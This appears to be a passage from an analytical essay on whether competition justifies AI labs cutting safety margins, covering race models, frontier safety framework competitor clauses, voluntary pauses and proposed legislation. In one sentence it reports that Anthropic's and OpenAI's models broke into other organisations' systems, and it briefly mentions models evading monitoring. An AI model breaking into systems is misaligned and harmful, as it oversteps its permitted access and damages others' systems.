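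A lab that stopped for half a year by itself could lose its place to several rivals. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the American labs' usual lead over China at six to twelve months at most, and that their leads over each other are shorter still.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that slowing down may set labs back less than it seems, because haste causes delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Parrack also thinks America's real advantage over China is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American labs could therefore use part of that advantage for safety and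 still keep up with China. But this helps them only if they slow down together, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground first to other American labs, which don't share China's disadvantage in computing power.

It is less clear that those rivals are much more dangerous. Anthropic's framework scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, but its score was only 34%. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overestimate its own safety measures and underestimate its competitors'.

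Rivals may also slow down when the leader does, because some of them copy it. In July 2026, Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorized *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Smuggled chips, espionage and training environments bought from American suppliers also help these companies. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the better question is how wide the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if someone can steal or copy it overnight, so time spent on security may protect a lead better than time spent extending it.

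### An example with two labs

Suppose a careful lab is about to build a model with a new and dangerous level of ability. The model would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe if built now, or 1% if the lab first paused for six months to improve its safeguards. A rival is four months behind, and its model would carry a 6% risk. Suppose for now that only the first model at this level is dangerous, perhaps because its owner can use it to defend against later ones.

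If the lab pauses and the rival keeps going, the rival gets there first and the risk rises from 2% to 6%. If the rival were eight months behind, the careful lab would still be first and the risk would fall to 1%.

In practice the lab will be unsure of the gap. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes the lab and b is the rival's risk, the total risk with a pause is (1 − q) × 1% + q × b. The pause lowers the total risk if q is below 1%/(b − 1%).

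| Rival's risk | A pause lowers total risk if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 6% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |

A lab that is only slightly safer than its rival therefore has little reason to fear losing the lead. But if the rival is ten times as dangerous, even a small chance of losing the lead matters.

The leader can pause for longer if its rival relies on copying it, and a rival that could only copy would never overtake. Suppose half of the rival's speed comes from studying the leader's new models. While the leader releases nothing, the rival moves at half speed and needs eight months to close the four-month gap, so the leader can pause for six months and still be first.

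The assumption about being first matters most. Suppose each lab's model adds an independent risk, whichever comes first. Without a pause, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.94, or 7.9%. With a pause, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or 6.9%, however fast the rival moves. Williams and colleagues think loss of control could work like this, since two models that each carry a 1% risk could make it twice as likely as one such model would. The competition argument is strong only if the first lab to reach some level can make the second lab less dangerous.

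### Racing to the precipice

The example treats each lab's carefulness as fixed, but labs may cut safety because they are racing. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much safety labs would give up. Each lab has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and s is the probability that this AI doesn't cause a disaster.

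A lab values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the labs. If e is 0, the lab doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the rival, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The rival will therefore hold back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

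More enmity makes the race more dangerous. Adding labs can too, by narrowing the gap between the top two. If capabilities fall at random within some range, that gap averages a third of the range with two labs and a sixth with five. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. Two labs that know neither capability each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both, the leader's safety level averages 0.33, because labs cut safety most when they know they are nearly equal.

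This gives the competition argument some support, since a leader that is further ahead can take more care. But when enmity is below 1, Δ/e is greater than Δ, so the leader can give up more than its whole lead for safety without losing. The rival could overtake, but it would rather see the leader win safely than win a riskier race itself. A lab that assumes its rivals will take any risk to beat it will cut its margins further than it needs to.

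In the model, the first AI decides everything, labs choose their safety level once, and they all understand the danger. Real labs release one AI system after another, can respond to each other's choices, and disagree about the risk. The model also leaves out governments. It is better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength.

### What the frameworks let labs do about rivals

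Several labs account for competition in their frontier safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 considered how much risk their models added relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and provide evidence that they are.

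Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September, but it may still lower its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Anthropic's version 2.2 contained a permission much like OpenAI's. Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0 with three promises, set out in Appendix A, two of which apply only to models past its threshold for automating AI research.

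- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

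None of these promises covers a careless rival close behind, the case that matters in the two-lab example. The first promise stops applying if even one competitor is close, and the second if even one is careless. The first is unlikely to apply because American labs are only months apart. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The older clauses rest on the idea that one lab's strict safeguards do little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that a lab can establish this. It would have to measure a rival's model, although labs struggle to measure even their own, and know the rival's safeguards, some of which are secret. It would then have to show that lowering its own safeguards would make no real difference. A terrorist who doesn't know which model has the weakest protections might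 use the best-known one, and another might combine two models that are more useful together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users whatever other companies do.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Courts may also reject this excuse, because a company that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

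### How a moving baseline drifts

When labs judge each release against their rivals' latest models, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose labs take turns releasing models, and each allows itself up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available. If the first model carries a 0.1% risk and every lab uses its full allowance, the risk is 0.26% after ten more releases and 1.1% after 25. If the labs had measured each release against the first model, the limit would have stayed at 0.11%.

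Those 26 releases have about a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe. Each rival's uneventful release would make the new baseline look acceptable, so a clean record would help hide the drift even though no lab had cited that record as a reason to loosen its margins.

If two labs both followed OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer, neither could go below the other, and this drift between them would stop. But OpenAI could still loosen its own margins in response to a third lab that had no such rule and kept loosening. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safety norm and many others lower their protections at once.

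### The race to the top

Amodei describes an opposite mechanism, the "Race to the Top". A careful lab publishes its safety techniques for others to adopt. Its responsible practices attract good staff, so other labs have to match them. It also shares its risk analysis so that the public can oversee the industry better. If this works, one lab's wide margins can lead other labs to widen theirs.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible, but it is the recollection of a chief executive with a stake in the answer, and he doesn't name the practices or count the cases.

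The spread of frontier safety frameworks is better evidence of imitation. Thirteen organisations had one within about two years of Anthropic's first, though an international summit had also pushed companies to write them. Labs may also copy each other when they loosen their margins. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, DeepMind added one the following February, and OpenAI did so in April. These dates fit imitation about as well as the spread of the frameworks does, though they don't prove that DeepMind and OpenAI copied Anthropic.

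Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety. Amodei also says that a lab in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for cutting margins to stay in first.

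Others doubt that Anthropic sets a good enough example. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

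Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, defends the strategy they attacked. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Both sides could be right, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe. The competition argument requires only that Anthropic be more careful, but if the difference is small, the table above shows that Anthropic could pause without serious loss.

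### Proposals to slow down together

If the careful lab and its rival in the example both paused for six months, the careful lab would still be first and the risk would fall to 1%. Many people inside the labs want such an agreement. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. Some investors replied that the leading companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors.

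That September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for placing outside evaluators in every frontier lab, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

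Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Public support hadn't slowed the work much by November, when ABC News (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

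In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
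- Companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future models.
- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period roughly shows how much competition reduces a lab's margin. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks.

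Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop. Both are right that the voluntary wait is small, but it could still help show whether such a rule works in practice.

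### What should a shared limit measure?

Labs can't keep to a common limit without a common measure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes how Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that in November 2026 Pachocki proposed *perplexity* as a shared metric for limits across the industry. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before the later stages of training, with a lower score meaning better prediction. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter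 than people AI can get*.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. He admits that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such openness makes a race more dangerous. But the model doesn't include the possibility that labs use openness to agree on limits and check that others are keeping to them, which could make the world safer.

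Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together. This is a small but well-documented case of one lab, Anthropic, matching the openness of another, OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan considers pretraining loss, an equivalent measure, to be an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

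Pretraining loss does not reflect what models later learn through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

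These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, and Pachocki's common limits would use other measurements too. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure, and Anthropic's own threshold for AI research shows how open to dispute such measures are.

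### Bills in Congress

A law could bind rivals that wouldn't join a voluntary agreement. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, each lab would release several more models before then, with margins it had mostly chosen itself.
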